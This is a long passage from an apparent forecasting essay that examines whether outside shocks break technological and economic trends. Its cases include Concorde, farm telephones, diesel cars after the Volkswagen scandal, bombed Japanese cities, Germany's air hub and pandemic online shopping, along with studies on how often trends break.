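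Those five buyers accounted for 14 aircraft but took delivery of none. If the oil shock deterred all five, it halved Concorde's sales, from 28 to 14. Other airlines held options too, so the loss may have been greater, but it would have had to be many times greater to explain why sales fell so far short of a forecast of hundreds. Several of the remaining buyers were also wavering before the shock. Time noted that Japan Air Lines no longer needed Concorde to compete with Pan American and TWA across the Pacific, and might cancel if no rival used it on the route to Europe. Airlines had taken options partly because their competitors had, so each withdrawal gave the others less reason to buy.

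### The American ban in 2026

The 1973 ban was still in force in August 2026. Civil aircraft may fly faster than sound over the United States only with a special authorization, which the government grants for research and testing, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.

A 2025 executive order directed the FAA to repeal the ban, and the FAA (2026) has proposed replacing it with a noise limit. Operators would have to show that the boom at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That is less than a tenth of the average boom in Oklahoma City and about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Manufacturers hope to meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound, at a height where the shock wave bends upwards before it reaches the ground.

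The public comment period closed on 17 August 2026. The executive order also requires final noise standards by June 2027, and a bill before Congress would support the change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Permission to fly supersonic over land would restore only one of the two missing conditions. Popular Science notes that the economic problems of supersonic flight have not changed since the 1970s, and that the FAA made its proposal before testing how communities respond to the new aircraft.

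### Why American farms gave up their telephones

Telephones spread quickly among American farmers after Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s. Many farmers formed small companies with their neighbours, put up their own poles and shared a single line. By 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, compared with 35% of all American households. A forecaster would reasonably have expected most farms to have one by 1940.

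A million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920. Claude Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) estimates that at least a third of the farm homes that once had telephones lost them. The University of Michigan connects the losses to the Depression and says that rural lines, most of them built before the First World War, were deteriorating by the 1930s.

The 1930 census helps separate the Depression from what came before, because it took place in April, only six months after the stock market crash.

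| Year | Farms with telephones | Share of farms | Share of all households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2.5 million | 39% | 35% |
| 1930 | 2.1 million | 34% | 41% |
| 1940 | 1.5 million | 25% | 37% |

More than a third of the loss of farm telephones came before 1930, while telephones were becoming more common in the rest of the country. If farms had kept giving up telephones at the rate of the 1920s, about 1.8 million would have had one in 1940, about 300,000 more than actually did. By this rough estimate, the Depression caused about three-tenths of the total loss and roughly doubled the yearly rate of decline.

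The decline in farm telephones in the 1920s probably had its own outside cause. Farm prices fell by about 40% between 1920 and 1921, when wartime demand ended, and farm incomes stayed low for much of the decade. But low income cannot fully explain the decline, since the share of farms with a car rose from about 31% to 58% over the same ten years. Families had used the telephone to avoid trips to town. Those that could not afford both a telephone and a car often chose the car, which could take them there to shop, hear the news and see friends.

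Shared lines were also fragile. Suppose that 20 families share a line that costs $240 a year to maintain, so each pays $12. If five families leave, the others pay $16. If three more then leave, the remaining 12 pay $20 and can reach fewer neighbours. In practice, many groups probably kept the price down by neglecting repairs, so the service got worse and more families gave it up. A short period of low farm prices could end a service that might have survived if everybody had stayed.

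The share of farms with electricity roughly tripled during the 1930s, with the help of cheap federal loans from 1935. Farm telephones had no such programme. The Communications Act of 1934 set a goal of telephone service for everybody "so far as possible", but provided no loans for farmers to repair their lines.

Farm telephones began to recover when incomes rose during the Second World War. In 1950 about 38% of farms had one, almost the same share as in 1920, but there were fewer farms by then, so only about 2.1 million had telephones. In 1949 Congress extended the cheap loans to rural telephone companies, which used them to replace the old shared lines. By 1959 nearly two-thirds of farms had a telephone. Demand had survived, but the share of farms with telephones clearly passed its old peak only after almost forty years, once incomes had risen and new lines had been built.

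### Diesel cars before and after the scandal

Diesel's share of new cars in western Europe rose from about 14% in 1990 to about 55% in 2011. Most European governments taxed diesel less heavily than petrol. Diesel engines also burn less fuel per mile and so emit less carbon dioxide, which helped carmakers meet European limits. Carmakers expected diesel to help them meet the stricter limits due in 2021 too.

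On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

| Period | Diesel share of new EU cars | Petrol share of new EU cars |
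|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 52% | about 44% |
| 2019 | about 31% | about 59% |
| January–October 2025 | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| January–October 2026 | 6.9% | 20.8% |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *EU car registrations rise 2.6% in October* (Anews, 2026). They exaggerate the fall somewhat, because the European manufacturers' association counts diesel cars with a small electric motor as hybrids (Nedelea, 2026, *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*). Britain has also left the EU since 2015.

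Diesel had already passed its peak when the scandal broke, but its share had slipped by only about three percentage points in four years. Much of the decline came from France, where diesel's share fell from about 73% in 2012 to about 57% in 2015 as the government reduced diesel's tax advantages and small petrol engines improved. In Germany the share had been steady at around 48%.

If the earlier decline had continued, diesel would have had about 49% of the EU market in 2019, about 18 points more than its actual share. Nearly all the buyers who made up the difference chose petrol, since fully electric cars were still only about 2% of sales. The shift to petrol suggests a problem specific to diesel, but the scandal was not the only possible cause.

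A stricter European emissions standard became compulsory for all new cars in September 2015, the same month the scandal broke. It more than halved the nitrogen oxides that diesel cars could emit, and the equipment needed to comply added most to the price of small cars, whose buyers are least willing to pay more. Britain raised the tax on new diesels in 2018.

City bans appear to have mattered more than either. In Germany the diesel share fell by only about two points in the year after the scandal, to 46%, and then by about seven points a year, to 39% in 2017 and 32% in 2018. A court in Stuttgart backed driving bans in July 2017, and in February 2018 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that cities could exclude older diesels to reduce air pollution. New diesels were exempt, but buyers in 2018 could not be sure that the exemption would last or what their cars would be worth in five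 years.

The bans were partly a result of the scandal, though environmental groups had already been suing German cities over air quality for years. After 2015, officials tested other makers' diesels on the road and found that many also emitted far more than in the laboratory. Cities could no longer argue that newer cars alone would solve the problem. Volkswagen's sales recovered quickly, and in 2016 it became the world's largest carmaker. Buyers seem to have lost trust in diesel engines, and in governments' willingness to tolerate them, more than in the company.

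Since 2019 buyers have been moving away from petrol cars as well as diesels. In the first ten months of 2026, EU sales of diesel cars fell by 20.6% and sales of petrol cars by 20.1%, while fully electric cars took 23.4% of the market, up from 16.4% a year earlier. In 2015 diesels made up about 54% of the new cars that ran on petrol or diesel alone. That share fell to about 34% in 2019 and about 25% in 2025, and stayed there in 2026, so diesel is no longer losing ground to petrol.

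A rough estimate from the same figures is that the loss of trust still lowers diesel's share of the EU market by about 8 points. If diesel had kept its 2015 ratio of sales to petrol, its share in 2026 would be about 15% instead of 7%. The rest of the fall from 52%, about 37 points, would have happened anyway as hybrid and electric cars replaced older types. This estimate assumes that the scandal did not speed up that replacement, but it may have, because Volkswagen announced a large programme of electric cars the year after the scandal.

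### Which shocks started a decline

All three declines began before the shocks that people usually blame for them. Concorde had lost its most important customers before the embargo, farmers had been giving up telephones for a decade before the crash, and diesel sales were slipping before Volkswagen's cheating became public. American reactor orders had likewise collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island.

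The shocks differed greatly in how much they contributed to each decline. The Volkswagen scandal and the bans and taxes that followed increased diesel's loss of market share from less than one percentage point a year to about five. Without them, diesel would probably have kept almost half the market until electric cars arrived. The Depression roughly doubled the rate at which farms lost their telephones, but the number of farm telephones would have fallen anyway. The oil shock made the least difference, because the airlines that made up most of Concorde's market had already withdrawn.

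Supersonic airliners began to decline because of rising costs and opposition to noise, both of which grew out of the programmes themselves. Diesel cars began to decline because of changes in French taxes and better petrol engines. The farm telephone is the only one of the three whose decline may have started with an external shock, the fall in farm prices in 1920 and 1921, nearly a decade before the Depression. Its market is also the only one that has come back.

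## Why some shocks change a trend for good and others fade

Telephone ownership on American farms had recovered by the 1950s, but diesel car sales have not recovered, and many of the office workers who began working from home in 2020 still do so for part of the week. Economists have two theories that could explain why some trends recover and others do not, and have tested them mainly on cities.

One theory holds that lasting conditions, such as a good harbour or a low price, fix a single path for a place or a technology. A shock pushes it off the path, but the conditions pull it back, so the shock appears in the data only as a pulse. Another theory holds that the same conditions allow several stable outcomes, and that past events decide which one occurs. A small shock still fades, but a large one can move a town to another stable outcome, where it stays after the shock has ended. This is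 called hysteresis, and it appears in the data as a level shift.

### A town with more than one stable size

Suppose two neighbouring towns have 100 workshops between them. Each town has a foundry, which needs at least 30 workshops as customers to stay open. Land is cheaper in the town with fewer workshops, so new ones tend to open there, and the split drifts back to 50–50 as long as both foundries stay open.

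Suppose a fire drives 15 of a town's 50 workshops to another town. The remaining 35 are enough to keep the foundry open, and after some years the town has 50 workshops again. If the fire had driven out 25, the foundry would have closed with only 25 left. The workshops that need castings would then have left too, and perhaps 10 would remain. Rebuilding the burnt streets would not bring the others back without a foundry, so the town would stay at 10 workshops, even though it had the same land and harbour that once supported 50.

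After the smaller fire, both theories predict a full recovery. Davis and Weinstein (2008) explain in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* that a test therefore needs a shock large enough to cross a threshold, if one exists. The shock must also end, because a continuing shock would keep a town small under either theory. Few events meet both requirements, and most of those that economists have studied come from the Second World War.

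### Japanese cities after the bombing

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half of the structures in those cities, and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein 2002) tracks the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80% of these cities had almost no war damage, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo was out of the bombers' range. American commanders spared Niigata and Kitakyushu because they wanted them as possible targets for atomic bombs, and Nagasaki was hit by an atomic bomb only because cloud hid the intended target.

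Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards. If every shock were permanent, as in the unit-root case that Perron tested on national output, a city's wartime losses would not affect its later growth. If shocks fade completely, each city should regain exactly what it lost, and the coefficient linking the two growth rates should be −1. Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, to keep ordinary fluctuations out of the estimate.

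The coefficient for growth up to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city had regained its relative size within about 15 years. This would overstate the recovery if the Americans had happened to bomb fast-growing cities more heavily. After allowing for prewar growth, Davis and Weinstein estimated −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965, which means that cities had made up three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960, and government reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

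Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the best evidence that the bombed cities' recovery reflected more than people's wish to go home. Most of the people who left the bombed cities were refugees, who could return, but the atomic bombs killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Other cities of similar size were close enough to take over the two cities' role, and fear of radiation discouraged newcomers. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima a little later than most.

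In their 2008 paper, Davis and Weinstein looked for thresholds in 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries. Several stable outcomes seemed more likely for single industries than for whole cities, because a harbour or a wide plain may determine how large a city becomes but can hardly determine whether it makes metals or machinery. If there were a threshold, the cities that lost most of an industry should have recovered only part of it. Davis and Weinstein found no sign of this, and cities typically regained even the particular industries they had lost. Their test assumes that the threshold is the same proportional loss everywhere, for example 40% in both Tokyo and Osaka, so it could miss thresholds that vary from city to city.

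A full recovery also does not prove that geography caused it. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, reports that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years, and that the location's observed natural and physical features do not explain this. People and firms seem to have returned because they expected others to return too. Even when a city has several possible outcomes, it can go back to the old one if everybody expects it to.

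### The air hub that stayed in Frankfurt

Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, argue that bombing may be too weak a test of whether a shock can change a trend for good. Roads and some buildings survive, owners keep their plots, and planning rules still apply, so people rebuild where they built before. They note that studies of West Germany and Vietnam also found quick recoveries from bombing, though two found some lasting change among West German cities. They instead studied how the division of Germany, which lasted four decades, affected one industry, air travel.

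In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe. It handled 30.8% of German air passengers, and Frankfurt handled 9.5%. After the war West Berlin was about 200 kilometres inside East German territory, and aircraft from West Germany could reach it only through a few corridors. Frankfurt overtook Berlin in 1960, and by 1988 Frankfurt had 36.5% of West German passengers and Berlin had 8.4%. Germany reunified in 1990 and moved its parliament back to Berlin, but in the following decade Berlin's share of passengers fell slightly while Frankfurt's rose a little.

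Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about a tenth of Germany's air traffic, so a forecaster in 1937 would have had little reason to favour Frankfurt. Its later advantage probably came from the American military, which chose Frankfurt as its European air terminal in 1948. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway.

Invented numbers can illustrate the model that Redding and colleagues use. Suppose a hub is worth 100 in Berlin and 90 in Frankfurt, and building one costs 30. Division cuts Berlin's value to 50. Frankfurt's lead of 40 is now more than the building cost, so the hub moves. Reunification restores Berlin's value to 100, but moving back would gain only 10 and still cost 30, so the hub stays in Frankfurt. If division had cut Berlin's value only to 65, Frankfurt's lead of 25 would not have covered the building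 cost, and the hub would have stayed in Berlin. A high building cost therefore makes a lasting change rarer, because only a large shock can cause it, and harder to reverse.

Redding and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence against the idea that Berlin had simply become a worse place for a hub. Of the 16 western European countries they compared, all except Germany had the same largest airport in 2002 as in 1937, and it served the largest city. In 2002, 5.07 million departing passengers had travelled less than 50 kilometres to reach a Berlin airport, compared with 4.55 million in Frankfurt. Frankfurt's total was nearly 24 million because it was a hub, with almost half of its passengers changing planes.

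Finally, they estimated the value of moving the hub. At an assumed profit of €10 per passenger, even 2.5 million extra passengers a year would add only about €0.86 billion to the hub's long-run value. Berlin was then planning a new terminal that would cost about €2 billion and be at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. These figures are rough, but the cost is much larger than the gain. The evidence is limited because Germany is a single case and the data cover only about a dozen years after reunification.

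### Towns that outlived their purpose

Many North American towns began where rapids or falls blocked a river. Boatmen had to unload there and haul their goods overland, a practice called portage. The falls also powered early mills. Canals, railways and steam engines later took away both advantages. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) found that the old portage sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest still influence where activity is concentrated. An earlier version, *Portage*, reports that their importance had increased over time.

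Davis and Weinstein found that Japan's most crowded regions in 725 were largely the same as in 1998, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two rankings. They think the most likely reason is natural advantages, such as a coast or a plain. But the American portage towns, which suffered no sudden shock, kept their lead even after their natural advantage had gone. Long persistence is therefore compatible with either theory, and only a case in which the original advantage disappears can distinguish between them.

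A town might keep its lead because its streets and buildings are already there, or because people and firms gain from being near many others. The working-paper version of *Portage and path dependence* contrasts these explanations. If old buildings were the whole reason, the lead should shrink as they wear out and people build new ones elsewhere. If people gain from being near one another, the lead can last indefinitely or grow. The reported increase in the lead fits the second explanation better.

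### The online shopping boom

When shops closed in the spring of 2020, many of their customers bought online. Online sales made up 1.8% of all American retail sales in the third quarter of 2003, according to Census Bureau data in *Table Data* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED service. The share reached about 11% in 2019 and jumped to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020. It had risen by just under 0.6 percentage points a year from 2003 to 2019, so the jump was equal to nearly nine years of growth.

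The Canadian company Shopify, which sells software to online shops, expanded because its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, bet that the share of spending that goes online would permanently jump ahead by five or even ten years (Fortune, 2022). In July 2022 he cut about 1,000 jobs, a tenth of the staff, and told employees he had got it wrong. Online spending was still growing, he wrote, but its share was returning to "roughly where pre-COVID data would have suggested". The same month, Amazon said it would delay or cancel 16 American warehouses, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*.

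Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022), in *Back to Trend*, found that the online share of card spending jumped and then fell back toward its earlier trend in most of the 47 economies they studied. They used records of every payment on the Mastercard network from January 2018 to April 2023, and estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the 2018 and 2019 shares and extending it. At the peak, the online share averaged 57% above its 2019 level. By April 2023 it was 16% above that level and only about one percentage point above the trend line. When they gave larger economies more weight, about a fifth of the peak deviation from the trend remained.

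The first version of the paper, as Cavallo (2022) summarised it in January 2022, still found a longer-lasting shift to online spending in retail and restaurants. In the revised version, the online share of spending in both had fallen below its old trend. A temporary change that fades slowly can look permanent for two years. In restaurants and bars, online orders had risen from 7.3% of card spending to 32.6% at the peak, so many diners must have tried ordering online and then stopped. Pharmacies, clothing shops and sellers of electrical appliances were among the few that kept a higher online share.

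Alcedo and colleagues trace the surge in the online share of spending to restrictions that kept people at home and government payments that gave them money to spend there. The share fell after both ended. To see whether firms and customers had learned to trade online, the researchers also measured the proportions of firms that had ever sold online and customers who had ever bought online. Both proportions kept rising while the online share of spending fell, which suggests that most people knew how to shop online and chose to go back to the shops.

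Online sales made up 17.1% of American retail sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). A year earlier the share was 16.3%, close to its level in the spring of 2020. How much of the pandemic jump has lasted depends on what the share would have been without the pandemic. A straight line through the 2003 and 2019 figures reaches about 15% in mid-2026, two points below the actual share, which suggests that nearly half of the jump has lasted. Extending the average percentage growth rate between those two dates gives about 24%, which would suggest that the pandemic slowed the growth of online shopping. Before 2020 the yearly gains were growing in percentage points but shrinking as a percentage of the share, so a reasonable estimate lies somewhere between the two projections, as does the actual share.

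### Conditions that favour a lasting effect

As in the hub example, people who moved because of a shock go back after it ends if they would gain more than they would lose by doing so. Investment in the new arrangement increases the loss, because the old one would need fresh investment too. Learning reduces the gain, since people who have tried the new arrangement may value it more. Coordination also discourages going back, because anyone who goes back alone loses the benefit of doing what others do. New rules can forbid the old arrangement or make it less valuable.

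A shock's duration matters mainly because it gives people time to build, learn and gather in the new place. Expected duration also matters. In polls during the 1980s, fewer than one in ten West Germans expected to see reunification in their lifetime, so airlines and airport owners had little reason to limit their investment in Frankfurt in case Berlin reopened.

The table sets these conditions against the cases. "Favoured" shows which arrangement people gained from keeping together.

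| Case | Investment in the new arrangement | Learning | Coordination | Changed rules | Duration of the cause | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Little | Little | Favoured the old sites | No | Months | No |
| German air hub | Heavy | Little | Favoured Frankfurt | Until 1990 | Over 40 years | Yes |
| Portage towns | Heavy | Little | Favoured the towns | No | Generations | Yes |
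| Remote work | Moderate | Much | Favoured staying at home | Temporarily | One to two years | Yes |
| Online shopping | Heavy, by sellers | Little sign of it | Weak | Temporarily | One to two years | Slight at most |
| London commuters after the strike | None | Some | None | No | Days | Yes, for some |

Heavy investment did not make the shift to online shopping last. Sellers and warehouse owners had spent the money, but shoppers decided where to buy, and they could go back to shops at no extra cost, since most were still there. In Germany, anyone who wanted to move the air hub back to Berlin would have had to pay for a second one. Investment seems to make a change last only when the people who could reverse it would have to pay to do so.

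How long a shock lasts is a poor general guide to whether its effects persist. A strike of a few days changed some commuters' routes for good, while shoppers gradually returned to their old habits after a year or two of restrictions. Duration is a better guide when comparing shocks of the same kind. For example, Australian states with longer lockdowns kept more home working.

Coordination can make a shock's effects last or reverse them. It kept the hub in Frankfurt, probably brought central Hiroshima back to the same streets, and may be keeping commuting low in some large American cities. To use this condition, a forecaster has to know whether people expect one another to return.

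The German border shows that a rule's effects can outlast its repeal. We can't tell whether the same is true of the American ban on supersonic flight over land, because the ban was still in force in August 2026.

Remote work and online shopping are the most useful pair to compare, because the same lockdowns increased both. Before 2020 anyone with a bank card could buy online, so the 11% share probably reflected what people preferred. Few employees, however, could choose to work at home. The lockdowns removed that barrier, whereas for most shoppers they only took away the option of buying in person. That explanation does not fit the London commuters, who had always been free to try another route.

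Learning is also the hardest condition to judge in advance. Being forced to work from home showed many people that they had been too pessimistic about it. For online shopping, the number of people who had ever tried it was a poor guide, because people who try something may not prefer it.

The list was also made in hindsight, and having five conditions for only six cases makes it easy to fit an explanation to a known result. A forecaster who applied it to online shopping in mid-2020 would have seen heavy investment, millions of people trying something new, and restrictions with no clear end, all of which would have supported Lütke's bet.

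## How often trends break and how often they survive

Choosing cases because their forecasts failed, as with reactors and city-centre offices, is hindsight selection. It leaves out the trends that continued despite a severe shock.

Suppose that severe shocks hit 40 out of 200 trends, and 10 of those 40 break while 30 survive. Another 10 trends break without any shock. A historian who collects only broken trends would find a shock behind half of the 20 cases and might conclude that trends rarely survive a shock, because the collection leaves out the 30 that did.

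### Two trends that outlasted a crash

The Nasdaq index, which contains many American technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Meanwhile the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about 660 million in 2002, and passed a billion in 2005. Roughly as many people came online in the two years after 2000 as in the two years before, so the growth rate fell from nearly 50% a year to a little over 25% only because the total was larger.

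Shareholders lost money because they had paid for profits that most internet companies never earned. Internet users paid a monthly fee to a telephone or cable company, and falling share prices gave them little reason to stop. The crash did more damage to businesses that needed investors' money to operate. Webvan, an American online grocer, closed in July 2001. Telecommunications companies cut their investment by roughly half in about three years, and some of the largest went bankrupt.

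Those companies had laid far too much cable, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic actually doubled about once a year, an eightfold rise in three years. Investors lost fortunes because they had expected this fast growth to be even faster.

The 2008 financial crisis began in mortgage lending, so it was more clearly external to the phone industry. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, and Apple's shares lost more than half their value in 2008. Smartphone sales still rose, from about 139 million in 2008 to 172 million in 2009 and nearly 300 million in 2010, although total mobile phone sales fell slightly in 2009.

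The crisis slowed the growth of smartphone sales to less than 4% year on year in the last quarter of 2008, but growth then recovered, which is the pattern of a pulse. Phone companies helped by selling handsets cheaply and recovering the cost through monthly contracts, so buyers did not have to pay the full price upfront during a recession.

These two examples were also selected in hindsight, since people remember them because the growth continued. They show that investors' wealth and the use of a technology can move in opposite directions, but not how often that happens.

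### Forecasting 53 technologies as if from the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a broader test. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and polyester, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they took only the latest six years of data available at the time and forecast that each technology's cost would keep changing at its average rate over those years. They forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

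The errors grow with the forecast horizon for two reasons. Random disturbances change the cost every year, and in Farmer and Lafond's model their effects are permanent, so they accumulate. The forecaster also measures the past rate of change imperfectly and repeats that error in each year of the forecast. If the forecaster uses *m* yearly changes to forecast *τ* years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

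With a history of five yearly changes, the squared error is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The squared error is 25 times as large at ten years, so the typical error is five times as large. Error in the estimated growth rate accounts for 20 of the 30, and a longer history reduces that part. With 33 yearly changes, the total falls to about 13.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for such runs and fitted its strength to the errors. The revised formula matched the errors well at almost every horizon.

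They did not exclude the years in which a trend broke. If large breaks had been common, very large forecast errors would have occurred more often than the formula predicts, and they found little sign of this. Common breaks would also have made older data misleading, but the forecasts improved as the history grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, which is consistent with fairly stable rates of improvement. Beyond 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

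Knowing how much of a product factories have made does little to improve a forecast of its cost. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with simple extrapolation over time, and finds that in the vast majority of cases both miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

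Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of price changes. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year, a trend that would bring it to about $0.15 in 2030. Their formula gives a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18, and a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, well below the central forecast for that year but within the range.

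Forecasting how much of a technology people will use is harder than forecasting its cost. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the past growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy. Panels had become cheaper than the trend implied, but the forecast of output was much too high. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

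### What the sample leaves out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and gas pipelines. They wanted to study only improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. A forecaster in the late 1960s would probably have included nuclear power, because utilities then expected cheap reactors. The test therefore omits some of the trends most likely to have produced large errors. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the technologies at random made little difference, but they removed them from the remaining 53, so this result does not show the effect of excluding the 13.

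Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series stop just before the oil shock, which raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material. The sample contains few large, heavily regulated projects that take a decade to build. It also cannot include products such as supersonic airliners, which sold in numbers too small to produce a long record of unit costs.

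### Whether 1929 and 1973 were breaks

Farmer and Lafond treat every disturbance as permanent, whereas 11 of Perron's 14 long series looked like steady trends with a single break in 1929. Those series cover between about 60 and 110 years, but Perron's test allowed for only one break in each, so we cannot conclude from the results that lasting breaks are very rare.

He also chose the date knowing what had happened. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to treating the crash and the oil shock as events that came from outside the economy, and argued that picking the dates this way amounts to data-mining. Suppose a series only wanders at random, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a break at any one date. An economist who tests one date chosen in advance will find a false break 5% of the time. One who looks through 20 unrelated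 dates and tests the most striking will find a false break about 64% of the time.

Zivot and Andrews let the data choose the date of the break and required stronger evidence to compensate. The case for a steady trend became weaker than Perron had found for many of the series, but stronger for several others, including industrial production and national output. Perron's conclusion holds for some of the most important series, but his count of 11 out of 14 is too high. Economists who allow for two breaks at unknown dates get results between Perron's and those of Zivot and Andrews.

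Nelson and Murray (1997) found in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP* that a disturbance lasting a single period can also make these tests falsely indicate a permanent shift in the trend.

The number of trend breaks in a series depends partly on the model. If every disturbance is permanent, the 1929 crash was an unusually large disturbance among many small ones, and a forecaster should widen the forecast range with each year ahead. If most disturbances fade, the range can stay narrow, but the forecaster has to allow for a small chance that the whole trend will shift.

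### Profitable technologies that few people pursued

Some technologies never develop a trend that could break. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists cases in which somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The group has investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. It lists others only as plausible cases, including airships, genetic engineering of humans, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

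The list does not separate technologies that a sudden event stopped from those that people resisted slowly. The histories of these six allow a rough division:

| Technology | Sudden event | Slow pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Chernobyl in Italy, Fukushima in Germany | Local opposition from the 1960s, stricter rules |
| Geoengineering | None | Opposition to experiments |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, 1972 | Ethics committees after a 1974 law |
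| CFCs | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Scientists' warnings from 1974 |
| Airships | *Hindenburg* fire, 1937 | Competition from aeroplanes |
| Genetic engineering of humans | None | Ethical objections and laws |

All six cases involved slow pressure, and four also involved a sudden event. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed a law on medical research within two years of the press exposing the study, but critics had been attacking unethical experiments since the 1960s. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships when the *Hindenburg* burned. The sudden events seem mostly to have hastened decisions that people were already moving towards.

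AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite Fukushima and Tuskegee, but it leaves open whether such incidents changed the course of a technology or merely gave its existing opponents memorable examples. In geoengineering, the clearest sudden event helped the technology. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than 20-fold in two years.

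The list cannot show how often people hold back from profitable technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* reports that the researchers looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, so they selected cases by outcome. The list has the opposite bias to Barnett and colleagues' list of simultaneous inventions. It is also unclear how profitable some of these technologies were. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, for example, but its maker might not have earned much more by selling it two months earlier.

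Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a longer list that includes human cloning and fracking, and concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her best evidence may be the unintended delay in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that societies can halt a dangerous technology, but concedes that governments have not banned or stifled most technologies.

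### A rough frequency

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, is the nearest thing to a count of how often trends break. It covers 11 series, such as the longest bridge span, the land speed record and the fuel efficiency of tractors, and AI Impacts marked by eye where progress stopped. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. That is 18 stalls in about 460 years of progress, or about 4% a year. At that rate, a trend has about a one in three chance of stalling within ten years.

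Most of these plateaus probably began without an external shock, because engineers reached a physical limit or exhausted a basic design and had to wait for a new one. Four of the 18 began between 1939 and 1943, when the Second World War changed research priorities. If the war caused all four, outside events stopped progress in fewer than 1% of the years, or about an 8% chance per decade. Perron's single break in 60 to 110 years implies a chance of 9% to 15% per decade.

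A forecaster with no other information might therefore start from a chance of about one in ten that an external shock will break a given trend within a decade. The true figure could easily be half or double that. The 11 series are a small, hand-picked sample, the group did no statistical analysis, and most of the series record the best performance anyone had achieved. None measures how many people used a technology, and Farmer and Lafond's solar example suggests that usage is less predictable.

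Technological progress interrupted by an outside event seldom returns to its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs for a pause with an outside cause followed by faster growth, which found one example. World War II halted progress in the land speed record in 1939, and jet engines, developed for aircraft in the meantime, allowed very rapid gains from 1963 to 1965. Even then, the record did not quite return to its old trend. After many other pauses, growth resumed at a similar rate (a level shift) or a slower one (a slope change). Technological records seem to recover less fully than the bombed Japanese cities did.

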